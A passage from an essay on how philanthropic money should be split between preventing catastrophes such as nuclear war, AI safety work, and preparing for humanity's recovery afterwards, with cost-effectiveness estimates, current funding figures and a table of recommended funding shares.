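Money could also go to preventing wars and pandemics. If the later attempt at AI is exactly as risky as the first, a setback adds to existential risk only when humanity fails to recover, so preventing every setback and guaranteeing recovery from every setback would each lower that risk by 0.135 points on the figures above. If the later attempt carries a 20% risk instead of 10%, preventing every setback would lower existential risk by 0.62 points and guaranteeing recovery by only 0.12. Prevention also saves the people the setback would have killed, so it should come first wherever the costs are similar.

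The costs may not be similar, because far more people already work on prevention. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a US government budget of $2 billion for nuclear non-proliferation in 2021. They also describe a framework called defence in depth, in which a disaster becomes an existential catastrophe only if prevention fails to stop it from starting, response fails to contain it, and resilience fails to let survivors recover. The three chances of failure multiply, so halving any one halves the chance of existential catastrophe. The usual advice under this framework is to fund all three equally, but this is right only if equal sums reduce the three chances in about the same proportion.

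Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* finds that at most one-thirtieth of philanthropic funding on nuclear risk goes to work on what happens after the first nuclear strike, rather than before it. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, thinks this work is neglected for bad reasons. In its view, people on the left do not want to suggest that anyone could control a nuclear war, and people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove. Founders Pledge recommends combining strategies that would fail for different reasons, and favouring those that still help in the worst cases.

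But most of the work Founders Pledge has in mind is response. *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* gives priority to controlling escalation, limiting a war and ending it. Keeping a one-warhead war from becoming a 2,000-warhead war would do more good than feeding the survivors of the larger war. The one-thirtieth covers all of this work, so recovery's share is even smaller.

A critic replied that the figure exaggerates the neglect, because governments and donors would rush to fund such work once a nuclear weapon had exploded. This is a fair point about diplomacy, but a food factory needs years of testing, so money raised after a large war would come too late.

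Preparing to recover could also make leaders more willing to fight. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason he reduced the Soviet arsenal, so confidence in surviving one might have the opposite effect. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that preparation would lose about 1% of its benefit through larger arsenals. They reason that nuclear winter raised the expected deaths from a war roughly tenfold, and that arsenals fell by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which lowered the potential damage by perhaps 10%. One historical case is thin evidence, but there is some room for error. In the formula, preparations that raise r from 97% to 98% reduce existential risk unless they also raise the chance of a setback from 5% to 7.5% or more. A much smaller rise could still kill more people than the preparations save.

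### Buying things before they are needed

A charity can't just invest its money and wait for a collapse, because its shares, bank and currency could all become worthless at once. Food, seed, tools and archives have to be in place beforehand, and the people who will use them have to know where they are. MacAskill argues that the risk of setbacks after superintelligence is a reason to save more money for that period. Those savings could pay for prevention after AI arrives, but they wouldn't help people whose banks had already failed.

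Each year of waiting also adds risk, since a war could start at any time. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore recommend spending most of the $100 million within a few years and a smaller amount on upkeep afterwards. Biofuel engineers, for example, already know how to turn plant fibre into sugar, so a funder could hire them now instead of training new specialists.

It makes sense to fund the cheapest measures first. Making sure governments know which foods to produce costs far less than building a pilot factory. The archive of manuals and safety research described earlier would cost about $885,000. If AI safety work costs $2.5 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, and there is a 0.5% chance of a collapse in which survivors need the archive, the archive would have to lower the risk from the later attempt to build AI by only about 0.007 percentage points to be as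 cost-effective. That seems achievable if the archive helps safety more than it helps people build AI. A permanently staffed refuge would have to reduce risk by much more, because it needs food, spare parts and new crews every year.

Denkenberger and colleagues also suggest that donors could ask governments to promise them part of whatever the preparations save in a disaster. The donors could then spend that money on AI safety. The idea is ingenious, but a government in the middle of a famine might not keep its promise.

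### Current funding

Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge told 80,000 Hours that philanthropists spend roughly $32 million a year on all nuclear risk. If no more than a thirtieth of that goes to work on the period after the first strike, then hotlines, escalation research, food and everything else receive at most about $1 million a year. Government spending is harder to count because much of the planning is secret.

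The field lost about half of its philanthropic support when the MacArthur Foundation wound down its programme, according to Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) has since announced a joint fund with up to $10.2 million to start with, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years. Its named topics are security in outer space and emerging technologies such as AI. Grants for recovery are possible but not an announced priority.

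Resilient foods had received less than $1 million directly by the time of the 2022 paper, mostly as volunteers' time. Companies had spent more on some of the same foods for commercial reasons. With so few funders, a single foundation's decision could double the field's size or shut it down. A donor who starts a stockpile or refuge should therefore set aside money for its upkeep from the start.

### What share recovery deserves

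The best share of spending for recovery depends on what one believes about s, r and the risk from AI. If returns diminish as Denkenberger and colleagues assume, each kind of work should get money in proportion to the existential risk that doubling its funding would remove. The table uses their estimate that doubling AI safety work averts 3% of AI catastrophes. It also assumes, without evidence, that doubling recovery work closes a tenth of the gap between r and 100%. The risk from AI is 10% for both attempts unless stated otherwise.

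| Belief | Share for recovery |
|---|---|
| Recovery is almost certain (r = 99.9%, s = 5%) | 0.2% |
| AI is very close (r = 97%, s = 1%) | 0.9% |
| Middle case (r = 97%, s = 5%) | 4.5% |
| Recovery is doubtful (r = 80%, s = 5%) | 24% |
| AI is fairly safe (1% risk for both attempts, r = 97%, s = 5%) | 34% |
| AI is far off and recovery is doubtful (r = 80%, s = 20%) | 60% |

These are shares of all the money ever spent on the two kinds of work. In the middle case, if AI safety gets $3 billion, recovery should get about $140 million, which is far more than it seems to have received. Someone who accepts the middle case should therefore give the next dollar to recovery, even though AI safety should get more than nine tenths of the total.

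The share drops to zero for anyone who is sure that AI will arrive before any catastrophe or that survivors would lose control of any AI they built, and for anyone who thinks preparation would make war much more likely. People who reject all three views can still disagree about whether recovery deserves 1% or 50%, mostly because they disagree about r. Engineers could narrow this disagreement by trying to make steel, fertiliser and simple electronics without cheap coal or imported parts. If they failed repeatedly, r would look lower, and recovery would deserve a larger share even if AI seemed close.
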